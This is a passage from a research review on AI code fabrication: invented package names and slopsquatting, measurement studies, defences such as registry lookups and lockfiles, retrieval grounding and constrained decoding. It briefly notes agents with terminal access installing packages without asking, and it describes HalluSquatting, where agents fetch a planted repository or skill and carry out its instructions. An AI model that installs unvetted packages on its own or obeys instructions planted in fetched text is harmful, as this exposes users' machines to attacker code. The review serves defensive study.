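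Comments may make fabrications harder to catch. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, had 173 programmers solve a problem and then offered them an AI-written solution with or without comments. They measured adoption by how closely the submitted code resembled the AI's. Comments significantly affected adoption, regardless of the programmer's expertise. If people rely on comments when deciding what code to use, a false comment could lead them to accept faulty code, and neither a type checker nor a test would detect that the comment is false.

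### What a flag is worth

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce more false alarms than real finds if fabrications are rare. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and 5 percent of them contain a fabrication. A detector catches 70 percent of the fabrications and wrongly flags 4 percent of the grounded outputs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
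| Fabricated | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Grounded | 38 | 912 | 950 |

Of the 73 flagged outputs, only 35 are fabricated, so 48 percent of flags are correct. If only 1 percent of outputs were fabricated, the detector would catch 7 and raise about 40 false alarms, so 15 percent of flags would be correct. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore all flags.

The share of a model's rejections that are correct depends on how common fabrications are, so scores from a balanced benchmark don't carry over to daily work. In Erfanian and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 93.8 percent of the fabricated completions and 1.8 percent of the real ones. With equal numbers of each, 98 percent of its rejections would be correct. If 5 percent of 1,000 outputs were fabricated, it would catch about 47 of the 50 fabrications and wrongly reject about 17 real outputs, so only 73 percent of its rejections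 would be correct.

A second detector with the same 70 percent recall would catch all but 4 or 5 of the 15 fabrications that the first one missed, if the two detectors' mistakes were independent. In practice they often aren't. If the 15 are false claims attached to working code, adding a type checker and more tests may catch none of them. A second check is most useful when it draws on different evidence, for example by searching the repository for each line that the model says it copied.

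## Invented packages and the limits of a registry lookup

A program can check with one request whether a registry holds a package with a given name, which seems to provide this kind of independent evidence. However, strangers can add packages to a public registry, but not to a repository that a model is supposed to copy from. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads (Churilov, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026). Someone can therefore register a package name days after a model invents it, and choose what the package contains.

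### From a wrong name to running code

If the registry has no package under an invented name, the installer reports an error and the user loses a little time. But if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code can run on the user's machine. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the word "slopsquatting" for this attack in April 2025.

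A Python program that imports a missing package stops with an error and doesn't install the package. The danger comes when someone responds by installing a package of that name, and an agent with terminal access may do so without asking. In Rust, a project downloads a package (a crate) only if its `Cargo.toml` lists it. But *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* notes that a crate can run code while the project is being built, before anyone starts the finished program.

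In typosquatting, an older attack, the attacker registers a near-miss of a popular package name and waits for people to mistype it. They would usually notice the mistake on a second look. With slopsquatting, the user copies the name exactly as the model wrote it, so rereading doesn't help, and the model may give the same name to many other people. ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages* describes an early demonstration in which researchers uploaded an empty package under the name `huggingface-cli`, which several models had repeatedly invented.

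### How often models invent packages

Spracklen and colleagues presented the first large measurement of invented packages at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. *PackMonitor* (2026) reports that 19.7 percent of the packages recommended in this study didn't exist, and that the models invented 205,474 distinct names. The average rate of invented packages was 5.2 percent for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open-source ones. These figures are out of date for current models, though they are still widely quoted.

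In April 2026, Churilov gave the same 39,969 questions to five newer models he describes as frontier models, and collected 199,840 answers. About half of the questions came from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest. He extracted package names from install commands and import statements. In November, he checked the names against the live registries, using two methods and repeating the check at least 12 hours later. He also compared creation dates, so a package that someone registered after the model named it still counts as invented. All figures are percentages:

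| Model | Invented, of all package mentions | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions | Answers with an invented package | No usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 2.34 | 1.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 2.75 | 18.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 5.64 | 2.74 | 3.39 | 8.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 2.66 | 1.97 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 5.95 | 2.67 | 2.15 | 31.51 |

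The rates per mention, 3.6 to 5.0 percent, are about the same as for the better commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one of the five with open weights, is no longer an outlier. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per answer, because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions. Of its answers that contained code, about 3.1 percent had an invented package, which puts it in the middle of the five.

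These numbers come from version 4 of Churilov's paper, which replaces all earlier versions. Press reports and blog posts often cite the old range of 4.62 to 6.10 percent.

The models answered without looking anything up, so the rates may be a poor guide to an agent that searches the registry first. The questions have also been public since January 2025. If the models trained on them, the rates are probably too low for new questions.

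The rate also depends heavily on the question. The models Churilov tested invented 2.3 to 3.1 percent of packages on the two sets of Stack Overflow questions and 4.8 to 5.4 percent on the two sets of model-written questions. Hillah and colleagues found a rate near zero when six models solved 189 ordinary tasks with mainstream libraries. But Dasu and colleagues found that when a request names a fictional package, models often accept it.

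All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These are about 5 percent of the 2,282 distinct invented names, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42 percent. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Of the 104 names, 54 are one character away from the name of a real package, so existing defences against typosquatting may catch some of them.

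This concentration also helps defenders, because a registry can block a short list of names. PyPI's rules and list of prohibited names already covered all but 41 of the Python names on an earlier version of Churilov's list.

### Do attackers register the names?

Churilov sent his list of shared names to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket on 29 April 2026, intending to keep it private. The next day he accidentally put it in a public code repository, where it stayed until November. He then used the mistake as a natural experiment, settling his analysis plan before he checked the registries.

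The main comparison was between 87 of the published names and 101 similar unpublished names that four of the five models had invented. Someone had registered two of the unpublished names and none of the published ones. The 95 percent interval for publication's effect on the registration rate runs from a fall of 6.9 percentage points to a rise of 2.5.

The study found no detectable effect, but its groups were small. Churilov calculates that it could reliably detect only a rise from 1 percent to about 10.5 percent. The archived copy of the list also had just 20 downloads, so few attackers may have seen it. I don't think this shows that publishing such lists is safe.

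People registered 25 of the 2,282 names (1.1 percent) within about six months. One of the packages contained malware, and two were empty or placeholders. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the other 22, and some may belong to researchers or to developers who happened to choose the same name.

About 2.7 percent of answers contained an invented package. If the invented names that were later registered appear in answers as often as the others, roughly 3 answers in 10,000 would name a package that didn't exist at the time but that someone registered within six months. Most of those packages may be harmless. The risk from any one answer is small, but models write a very large number of answers.

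At least 23 of the names the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the registries later removed. Some of these names may not be invented, since a model could have learned them while the packages were still available.

### Correct code that fails the lookup

Churilov's first list of shared names contained 26 correct Python imports. An import statement names a module, and the module's name can differ from that of the package that provides it. For example, `import cv2` is correct for an image library, but the package to install is `opencv-python`. Looking up the module's name may find nothing or an unrelated package.

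The largest single correction in version 4 concerned import names. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Churilov removed 296 of the 1,394 mentions previously counted as invented, and 189 of those 296 were imports of real packages. Some errors of this kind probably remain, because his table of module names covers only about 1,157 common modules.

A name can be correct in an import statement but wrong in an install command, because the installer looks for a package with exactly that name. Churilov therefore kept a name on the list if any answer told the user to install it.

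JavaScript has similar cases. `@ember/service` is a valid import in the Ember web framework, but it comes inside the `ember-source` package and has no registry entry of its own. Churilov's 104 include four such names, although outsiders can't register them because the Ember organisation owns every name that starts with `@ember/`.

Private code also fails a registry lookup. In *Slopsquatting* (2026), Schipper checked the 34 package names in a month of his own agents' install commands. Only one was missing from the registries, a tool he had written and never published. His first script had also mistakenly picked up the words "installation", "both" and "binaries" from the agents' prose, and all three were registered package names.

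### Wrong packages that pass it

A model asked for a tool to extract tables from PDF files may suggest `pip install tabula`, but the PDF tool is `tabula-py`. PyPI does have a package called `tabula`, which formats text tables and had its last release in 2012.

The confusion is easy to understand, because code that uses the PDF tool correctly contains the line `from tabula import read_pdf`. The fix in tabula-py's *FAQ* for when that line fails is to uninstall `tabula` and install `tabula-py`. This mistake can happen without any malice, and a registry lookup would never catch it, because `tabula` is also a registered package.

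The example comes from *Names Can Hurt*, for which Raj and Sahu (2026) built a two-stage detector. The first stage looks up the package name on PyPI. If the package exists, a classifier uses its name, its number of maintainers and whether it links to GitHub to assess whether it looks suspicious. They tested the detector on 300 requests, 105 designed to make the model invent packages, using Llama 3.1 8B, with a larger Llama model as a fallback.

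The detector flagged 179 of 823 package mentions, and half of the flagged names already existed on PyPI. Raj and Sahu conclude that a registry lookup alone would miss half of the hallucinations. The exact share is doubtful, because they didn't check whether every flagged package was a poor imitation of another. One name, `pil`, accounts for 36 of the flags. It resembles `PIL`, the module name of the image library Pillow, so these flags largely reflect the same confusion between modules and packages.

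The classifier did no better than a simple rule based on maintainers and GitHub links, and an attacker could add a link. It also rates new legitimate packages as suspicious for months.

Asking a second model didn't help much either. When the smaller Llama model kept producing flagged names, the larger one also failed on the same request in 71 of 85 cases. Raj and Sahu suggest falling back to a model from a different family, but they haven't tested this. Churilov's five models had 104 names in common, so switching families wouldn't remove the problem.

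### Rust crates and a measurement problem

*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* reports a much higher rate than Churilov. Six models wrote code for 2,794 tasks, and 22.23 percent of the 48,494 crate names in that code were missing from the researchers' list of real crates. The rate ranged from 16.18 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.90 percent for Claude 4 Opus.

Many of these names belong to real parts of Rust that the study counted as invented crates. The paper gives the share as "over half" in one place and 45.47 percent in another. The most frequent name was `thread`, a module of Rust's standard library. The researchers attribute these cases to models referring to such modules without importing them properly.

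Some of this code may have been correct, though. The study extracts the first part of expressions such as `thread::spawn`, and the paper doesn't mention checking whether an earlier line had imported `thread`. The researchers also say their list of alternative crate names may be incomplete, so the true rate could be slightly lower than reported. The 22 percent figure is therefore best read as an upper limit, and it isn't comparable with Churilov's rates.

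This might also explain why model size made so little difference. Qwen2.5-Coder had a rate of 20.41 percent with half a billion parameters and 20.07 percent with 32 billion. If much of the rate comes from ordinary Rust code, a better model wouldn't necessarily lower it.

After excluding the confusions with modules, the researchers found that 86 percent of the remaining mentions were within five character edits of a real crate. That standard is loose for short names, since five edits can change nearly every letter. About 41 percent of the Rust mentions were within two edits, which is more telling, although Churilov dropped even a two-edit threshold because it matched 81 of his 104 names.

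The study also tried two remedies on three open models. In self-refinement, the model checked its own crate names and rewrote the code up to three times if it found a problem. In the other, retrieval, the prompt included five relevant crates from the 10,000 most downloaded, along with a list of commonly misused standard modules. The figures are percentages of crate names missing from the list:

| Model | No remedy | Retrieval | Self-refinement |
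|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 21.92 | 20.00 | 18.66 |
| OpenCoder | 19.28 | 18.32 | 17.06 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 20.07 | 20.41 | 17.76 |

Self-refinement helped every model a little, and retrieval made one slightly worse. Both remedies also led the model to write standard modules with their full path, as in `std::thread::spawn`. Full paths would also reduce false flags on correct code, so part of the improvement may not come from fewer invented crates. The researchers recommend a checker that distinguishes crates from modules and compares the code with `Cargo.toml`.

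### Incidents in 2026

The best-documented case is `react-codeshift`, an npm package that didn't exist until a security researcher claimed the name. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (2026), Eriksen, of the security company Aikido, traces the name to an October 2025 commit that added 47 model-written skills (instruction files for agents) to a public repository. At least two of the skills included an instruction to run `npx react-codeshift`, which downloads the package if necessary and runs it. The name combines those of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

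Because people copied the repository, a model had to invent the package name only once for it to spread. By 14 January 2026, when Eriksen registered an empty package under that name, it appeared in 237 repositories. Anyone who searched GitHub to check the name would have found hundreds of apparent confirmations, nearly all of them copies of the same mistake.

The package had about 74 downloads on the first day and then one to four a day. Eriksen attributes the first-day downloads to automated scanners and registry mirrors, and the later ones to agents following the skills. The latter explanation is plausible, but download counts don't show who made the requests. Nobody was harmed, because Eriksen registered the name before an attacker did.

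The same weakness affects other things that agents fetch by name. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied code repositories and skills, and called the attack HalluSquatting. People often ask an agent for a repository by its project name alone, so the agent has to supply the owner's name to complete the address. If it guesses wrong, it may fetch a stranger's repository, whose text can contain instructions that the agent then follows.

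Spira and colleagues found invented addresses in up to 85 percent of attempts to fetch repositories and up to 100 percent of attempts to install skills. Agents fetched a planted repository and carried out its instructions in 20 to 65 percent of attempts with real coding tools and 40 to 100 percent with general assistants. Each test had only 10 or 20 attempts, and the targets were mostly recent projects that a model is unlikely to remember. The researchers registered only harmless test resources and told the affected companies before publishing. They recommend making an agent search for a resource before it fetches anything.

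It's harder to say how much ordinary malware depends on invented names. In August 2026, Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) identified 846 components in one campaign. A researcher quoted by The Hacker News (2026) said the names appeared to be either slopsquatted or randomly generated. The campaign isn't a confirmed case of slopsquatting without evidence that models had suggested those names.

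### What each defence verifies

| Defence | What it verifies | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Registry lookup | A package with this name exists | An attacker's package, or the wrong real one |
| Age and metadata | The package has a history and a description | An old, unrelated package such as `tabula` |
| Publisher's identity | The release comes from the expected project | A release from a compromised project |
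| Approved list | Someone has accepted this package | A later malicious version, if the list covers only names |
| Lockfile | The files match those recorded earlier | A bad package that was there when someone made the record |

A lookup is still worth doing because it takes little effort and catches names that nobody has registered. But it doesn't catch a package that an attacker has registered, and neither does restricting the model to registered names as it writes.

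Age is useful because an attacker who reacts to a newly invented name must register something new. Hillah and colleagues flag packages less than 180 days old that have only one release, no named author or almost no description. They treat a flag as a reason to look, not as proof. For a recent package without an author, the estimated probability of a problem is

(3 + s) ÷ (10 + s + f)

where s is the number of earlier flags that reviewers confirmed and f the number they dismissed. It starts at 30 percent, which is the researchers' own guess, and falls to 10 percent after 20 false alarms and no confirmed cases.

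In their test, this check flagged ten pieces of code that a lookup had passed. All ten flags came from two real packages, and the researchers found neither to be malicious. The result shows that the check can detect new packages, but not that it can distinguish an attack from a new project.

Checking the publisher would catch the `tabula` mistake if the user knows which project should have published the tool. But the systems that identify publishers can fail. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, describes a weakness in npm's system for linking a package to the place its releases come from.

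An approved list is the strongest of these defences against invented names, because registering a package doesn't put it on the list. But someone has to review every new dependency, and the protection is only as good as that review.

A lockfile records the exact version of each dependency and usually a fingerprint of its files. This stops a later installation from silently fetching something different, but it doesn't check whether the first choice was right. If an agent adds an invented package and updates the lockfile, every colleague who installs from it will get the same package. A project could add the missing check by letting agents install from its lockfile but requiring a person to approve any new entry. The rule would also need to cover commands such as `npx` that can fetch packages outside the lockfile.

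## Giving the model the relevant source

Registry checks and approved lists catch a bad name only after a model has written it. A model may be less likely to invent anything if the relevant source is already in its context. This approach depends on a common explanation of fabrication, that a model writes something likely when the code it needs is missing from its context.

### Does missing code cause fabrication?

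In *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined code that six models wrote for 230 tasks from real Python projects. They found that 24.6 percent of the hallucinations conflicted with the project, for example by calling functions or opening files that didn't exist in it. In one task, the model called a nonexistent function, `generate_default_schema`, instead of the project's `generate_default_observer_schema_dict`. The model had only a description and the opening line of the function it was supposed to write, so it had little chance of getting the name right.

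The researchers then gave each model the ten snippets of project code whose wording best matched the task. The share of programs that passed their tests rose for all six models, but only by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points. This is a weak test of the explanation, because the snippets may not have included the code that the models needed, and the researchers did not count the conflicts again.

A better test is to give the model exactly what it needs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, did this with two recent Python libraries, ndonnx and numba-cuda, that their models were unlikely to have seen in training. The prompt contained the signature (name and arguments) and a description of every library function that the task required. The table gives averages for three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in percent:

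| | ndonnx, no specifications | ndonnx, with them | numba-cuda, no specifications | numba-cuda, with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library calls to nonexistent functions | 26.3 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 2.4 |
| Required functions that the model used | 21.1 | 46.9 | 26.1 | 52.6 |
| Programs that passed their tests | 19.9 | 40.3 | 11.6 | 18.7 |

The explanation holds up well for invented names. The specifications removed most of them, though part of the effect may come from a statement in the prompt that no other functions were needed. But the models still used only about half of the required functions, and most programs failed. In one case, a model called `ndonnx.where` with only a condition, although the specification also listed the two alternatives to choose between. Even DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, went only from 30 to 39 percent on numba-cuda.

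The specifications had no examples of the functions in use, which may have made them harder to apply. *NovelAPIBench* (2026) therefore recommends pairing signatures with runnable examples. Zhang, Li and colleagues instead trained the three models on practice programs that the models had written for each library. Without any specifications in the prompt, the trained models passed 42.8 percent of the time on ndonnx and 27.8 percent on numba-cuda, better than the untrained models with perfect specifications. But the trained models also invented functions more often (4.3 and 3.2 percent of calls). Training seems to help a model use a library, while having the specification in the prompt does more to prevent invented functions.

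In practice, nobody knows in advance exactly which functions a task requires. Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues (2026), in *XREPOTEST*, tried a more realistic addition. They asked models to write tests for functions in real repositories, first with only the function and its class signature, and then with the whole file that contained it. They sorted every result by its main problem. The figures are percentages of all results, before and after adding the file:

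| Language | Invented or invalid API use | Syntax or compilation errors | No error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 48.1 → 36.1 | 3.9 → 2.6 | 7.0 → 10.7 |
| Go | 18.9 → 14.4 | 25.0 → 20.4 | 22.5 → 31.6 |
| Ruby | 42.2 → 41.9 | 1.7 → 3.9 | 8.7 → 14.0 |
| Julia | 47.9 → 50.1 | 15.6 → 8.7 | 13.6 → 16.9 |
| PHP | 35.6 → 40.6 | 17.2 → 12.1 | 12.4 → 19.6 |

More tests worked in every language, but API hallucination clearly fell only in Rust and Go. Le Quang and colleagues suggest that in PHP the extra context gave the models more chances to misuse framework functions. Compilation errors may instead have been hiding some of the invented calls, because each result has only one label and PHP compilation errors fell by about as much as API errors rose. The added file also can't help with a function defined in a different file.

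Missing context therefore explains many invented names, but code also fails for other reasons. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) reaches a similarly cautious conclusion about bug repair. Models duplicated existing declarations and left out imports, which suggests they lacked context, but they also misunderstood project functions when editing the right place.

### Ways of finding the right code

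A large repository doesn't fit in a model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, and irrelevant text tends to make the model's answers worse. So a tool, or the model itself, has to choose what to include.

**Similarity.** The simplest tools rank pieces of the repository by their resemblance to the request. Zhang, Wang and colleagues cut files into overlapping windows of 20 lines and scored each window with the Jaccard index:

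J = number of distinct words in both texts ÷ number of distinct words in either

If the tool splits names at underscores and ignores numbers, the request "compute the total price with a discount" has seven distinct words and the function `total_price` from the earlier example has six. They share three, so J = 3/10. The new code may also have to call a helper named `round_cents(amount)`. If the helper has no words in common with the request, its score is zero, even though a model might invent such a function if it isn't shown the real one.

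Many tools use embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so a search can match related code that uses different words. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) describes remaining weaknesses. Cutting files into pieces can separate a method from its class, and a large repository has many pieces with similar wording. Finding a class's parent also requires an exact name, which approximate matching handles badly.

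RepoCoder, from 2023, alternates between searching and writing. According to *Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation* (2026), each round uses the previous round's code to improve the next search. Even an invented function name can help. If the first draft calls `round_to_cents`, which doesn't exist, the second search may find the real helper, `round_cents`, because the names share two words. The newer paper's method searches during writing, when the model reaches a token it treats as critical.

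**A graph of definitions and references.** RepoGraph, which Lee and colleagues tested on Gistify, parses the repository into a graph whose nodes are lines of code and whose edges connect definitions to the places that use them. An agent can ask for a function by name and get its definition and callers, however the code is worded. The graph has to come from the real code. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) found that a language model asked to extend such a graph may add functions that don't exist, so its system looks up each suggested name in the repository.

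A tracing tool runs a command and records the files and functions it reaches, in order. For that command, the trace is more reliable than a call graph, which also includes calls that might never happen. Tracing requires a working copy of the program, and the trace covers only the inputs used in that run.

**Agents that search the repository.** Many current coding agents search a repository with exact-text commands such as `grep`. These agents always see the current files and can follow a name from one file to the next. In Le Quang and colleagues' study, an agent that could search the repository and run code raised the pass rate on a subset of the Go tasks from 42.6 to 98.4 percent. On PHP, the pass rate rose only from 48.3 to 59.8 percent, and the share of tests that called the assigned function fell from 98.9 to 27.6 percent because the agent often tested easier functions instead.

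Searching also fills the context with raw output, so some agents delegate it to a subagent that returns a short report. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues compared this design with embedding search on questions about Python repositories, using four models. Embedding search answered 65.2 percent of the questions correctly. The subagent design answered 46.2 percent correctly and cost more than twice as much per correct answer. About 42 percent of its failures happened at the hand-off between the two agents, usually with no sign of this in the final answer. The experiment changed both the search method and the division of labour, so it doesn't show that `grep` is worse than embeddings. But a condensed report is a poor basis for copying code, since the main agent may never see the exact lines.

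Qin and Xie (2026) found in *Agent Retrieval Bench* that the best retriever varied sharply between tasks, such as finding the test for a piece of code or the other files that a change affects. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *CORE-Bench* that embedding models did much worse at finding code for an agent's task than on traditional code searches, although further training improved their results a lot. The three retrieval systems that Zhang, Li and colleagues tested found only 19 to 23 percent of the required functions for ndonnx and 4 to 10 percent for numba-cuda.

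### Extra help in Gistify

Gistify provides a more direct test of grounding, because its line existence rate measures how much of the output matches the repository. Lee and colleagues ran SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 on 50 pylint tests and added one kind of help at a time. All figures are percentages:

| Help | Execution fidelity | Line existence | Line execution | Runs that hit the step limit |
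|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0 | 65.0 | 58.3 | 14.6 |
| Prompt to predict the trace, then copy along it | 48.0 | 75.4 | 62.8 | 0.0 |
| Prompt to read the files recursively | 50.0 | 77.6 | 62.6 | 3.9 |
| RepoGraph | 52.0 | 76.1 | 60.1 | 6.0 |
| The true trace | 56.0 | 75.1 | 65.1 | 0.0 |
| A terminal that can run code | 52.0 | 73.1 | 64.2 | 16.0 |
| Running the new file after each edit | 56.0 | 74.3 | 64.2 | 10.0 |

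The recursive prompt told the agent to start from the test, find the modules it used, copy the needed code and repeat until nothing was missing. It gave the agent no code or new tools, yet it raised line existence by 12.6 points, more than the true trace did. The agent could already open every file, so much of its ungrounded code must have had a cause other than lack of access. Most likely, the agent hadn't read the right files or had read them and then written from memory.

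The true trace improved fidelity more. It lists the functions that run, which an agent would otherwise have to work out from the code. It also stopped runs from hitting the step limit, so some of the gain may come from the agent having enough steps to finish.

The samples are small. The rise in fidelity from 42 to 56 percent is seven more tests out of 50, and each setting ran only once. All six kinds of help appear to work, but they share a single baseline run. If that run scored low by chance, all six would look more effective than they are. This is less of a concern for the existence figure, because the same agent and model scored 66.3 percent across all six repositories, close to the baseline's 65.0 percent.

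Lee and colleagues found that putting the test function's text in the prompt helped most. Fidelity rose from 42 to 60 percent, and the Test F1 score, which measures how closely the generated test matches the original, rose from 68.4 to 85.3. A perfect copy would score 100, so the agent still failed to reproduce some of the text in its prompt.

Access to every file didn't make up for long traces. Fidelity on Gistify's hardest tests was about half its usual level (21 percent against 43). For the hardest tests, Lee and colleagues chose the 30 with the most function calls and the 30 that touched the most files, with some overlap. (Their counts by repository add up to 64 instead of 57, so the weighting behind the 43 percent may be slightly off.) These tests require more reading, more steps and more understanding, so the drop can't be due to understanding alone.

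Lee and colleagues then tested a model without tools, which received every file that the original run had touched and had to write the whole extraction in one go. They used only tests whose files fit in 128,000 tokens. The model copied lines more accurately than any of the three agents, as measured by line existence rate, but it was worse at choosing them. Its files ran successfully less often, and a smaller share of their lines executed. Asking it to reason step by step helped only modestly.

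The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the agents could revise their files and the model without tools couldn't. But it does separate two easily confused abilities that extraction depends on. One is copying faithfully, which is easier with the text in view, and the other is knowing which lines the program needs and how they fit together.

### Whole files, excerpts and compressed code

When space is limited, a tool can include a few whole files or shorten the code to fit more in. *Skip the Compressor* (Yang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on 300 recent bug reports and other issues, each from a different Python repository. GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 received the issue and some code, then wrote one patch (a set of line changes), which was graded by running the project's tests. For each issue, all the methods could use about the same number of tokens.

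The researchers' own method shows the model a list of file paths and asks it twice, independently, which files need to change. It includes the files named in both answers, whole and unaltered, and adds short passages that an exact search finds for related definitions or callers. In the table, the two middle columns are for GPT-5.6, and all figures are percentages:

| Code in the prompt | Lines left exact | Files to edit that were included | Solved by GPT-5.6 | Solved by Claude Opus 5 |
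|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole files chosen by the model | 100 | 79.0 | 43.7 | 46.7 |
| Whole functions, ranked by SweRank | 100 | 71.7 | 43.0 | 45.0 |
| Code blocks kept by LongCodeZip | 96.8 | 72.2 | 37.3 | 36.0 |
| Text with tokens deleted by LLMLingua-2 | 17.5 | 78.3 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
| Pieces ranked by keywords | 100 | 58.3 | 29.0 | 34.0 |
| Pieces ranked by embeddings | 100 | 57.9 | 22.7 | 33.7 |
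| The files that the real fix changed | 100 | 97.0 | 49.3 | 46.3 |
| None | – | 0 | 8.7 | 13.0 |

One issue was about error messages that lacked the `f` that makes Python fill in variables. The keyword search returned the project's issue templates, which use the same words as the issue. LLMLingua-2 kept the right file but deleted an `f` and some quotation marks from it. The model's patch then quoted a line that didn't exist in the original file, so it couldn't be applied.

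A tool that supplies the source can also make it inaccurate. To isolate the effect, Yang and colleagues deleted 20 percent of the tokens in every line of the code they had selected for GPT-5.6. The share of patches that could be applied fell from 98.0 to 78.7 percent, and the share of issues solved fell by 9.7 percentage points.

Some ways of shortening files worked about as well as keeping them whole. When LongCodeZip started from the same files as the researchers' method, it solved 44.7 percent with GPT-5.6, about the same as whole files. SweRank, which includes whole functions, was also within two points of whole files for both models. It seems best to choose the files well and, if they must be shortened, to remove whole lines. There is even less reason to delete parts of lines when a task requires exact copies.

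In the row with the real fix's files, GPT-5.6 wrote patches that applied 97.7 percent of the time but solved only about half the issues. Some of those failures may be due to missing code rather than poor understanding, since this row left out callers and related definitions in other files. Claude Opus 5 did no better with the correct files than with the files it chose itself. The experiment allowed only one attempt, though, and a full agent could reopen files and recover from some of these mistakes.

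### When supplied code misleads

Supplied code can also be out of date, for example because a search index was built before the latest changes. Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, took 17 functions from five Python projects whose arguments had changed, and asked two models to write code that called them. The prompt contained the current definition, the previous one, both or neither, without saying which was current. The table counts calls that followed the old definition, out of 17:

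| Definition in the prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 0 | 0 |
| Old | 15 | 13 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 4 | 5 |

With neither definition, each model got only one call right, and the models usually failed in other ways. The old definition led to a different kind of error, usually the omission of an argument that the function now requires. For example, one model called `chop_cells` with two arguments instead of three. Such code is grounded in an outdated version of the repository. The order of the two definitions did not affect the totals.

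The sample is small, the models are old, and Weng and colleagues chose the outdated code deliberately, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in practice. They suggest labelling each retrieved piece with its commit and rebuilding the index when the repository changes, but didn't test either.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and ignore current information. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models descriptions of 270 changes made to Python libraries after the models were trained. With only a short description, about three-quarters of the answers adopted the change at least partly, and 42.6 percent of those ran. With full documentation, 66.4 percent ran. Asking the models to reason about the documentation and check their answers against it raised the share that ran by about 11 percentage points.

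*What to Retrieve for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation?* (2025) found that code from the surrounding context helped most, while similar functions from elsewhere in the repository sometimes made results worse. Irrelevant documentation can also make results much worse. When Zhang, Li and colleagues added numba-cuda documentation to ordinary programming problems that didn't need the library, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's success rate fell from 85 to 59 percent.

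A search that always returns its ten best matches will do so even if the repository has nothing relevant. The model then gets similar-looking code and no indication that the requested function doesn't exist. Qin and Xie's benchmark includes 50 requests with no relevant file and 32 paired with the wrong repository, to test whether a retriever can return nothing. *RCL* (2026) points out that well-known systems such as RepoCoder try to improve what they retrieve but don't check whether it is enough to answer the request. It proposes a separate check before the model starts writing, after which the system could search again if it needs more.

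## Restricting generation to names that exist

A model sometimes calls a function that doesn't exist, even when its prompt lists the library's real ones. In an experiment with ndonnx by Zhang, Li and colleagues, 1.6 percent of library calls were still invented. Constrained decoding prevents this by blocking tokens that would break a rule, such as "after `order.`, write only a method that `order` has", at each step of generation.

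### How a mask works

Before the software picks each token, a separate program works out which tokens could still lead to valid code and produces a mask m, with 1 for each permitted token and 0 for the rest. The software then sets the model's probabilities for the blocked tokens to zero and divides the others by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again:

P_masked(t) = m(t) · P(t) ÷ Z, where Z = Σ m(u) · P(u)

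Z is the probability that the model had given to permitted tokens. The model itself doesn't change.

The checking program has to judge whether unfinished code could be continued into a valid program. An ordinary type checker can't do this, because it would reject `parseInt(num` for lacking a closing bracket. The check also has to be fast. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) let the model pick a token first, and only if that token fails the check do they block it and have the model pick again. For one small model, the first pick was acceptable 99.4 percent of the time. Checking the whole vocabulary at every step took more than five minutes per program.

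Suppose that an `order` object has three methods. `apply_discount` returns the price after a discount, `get_total` returns the price before it, and `get_date` returns the date. The next line of code needs the discounted price, and the model's favourite is `get_discounted_price`, which doesn't exist. A prefix tree stores the real names so that names with the same beginning share a branch:

```
order.
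├── apply_
│   └── discount
└── get_
    ├── total
    └── date
```

For simplicity, each name here has two tokens. The model gives `get_` a probability of 80 percent, `apply_` 15 percent and everything else 5 percent. After `get_`, it gives `discounted_price` 90 percent, `total` 8 percent and `date` 2 percent. The mask permits both `get_` and `apply_` at first, but only `total` and `date` after `get_`. The table shows each name's probability in percent:

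| Name | No mask | Mask at each token | Renormalised over whole names |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_discounted_price` (invented) | 72.0 | 0 | 0 |
| `apply_discount` | 15.0 | 15.8 | 65.2 |
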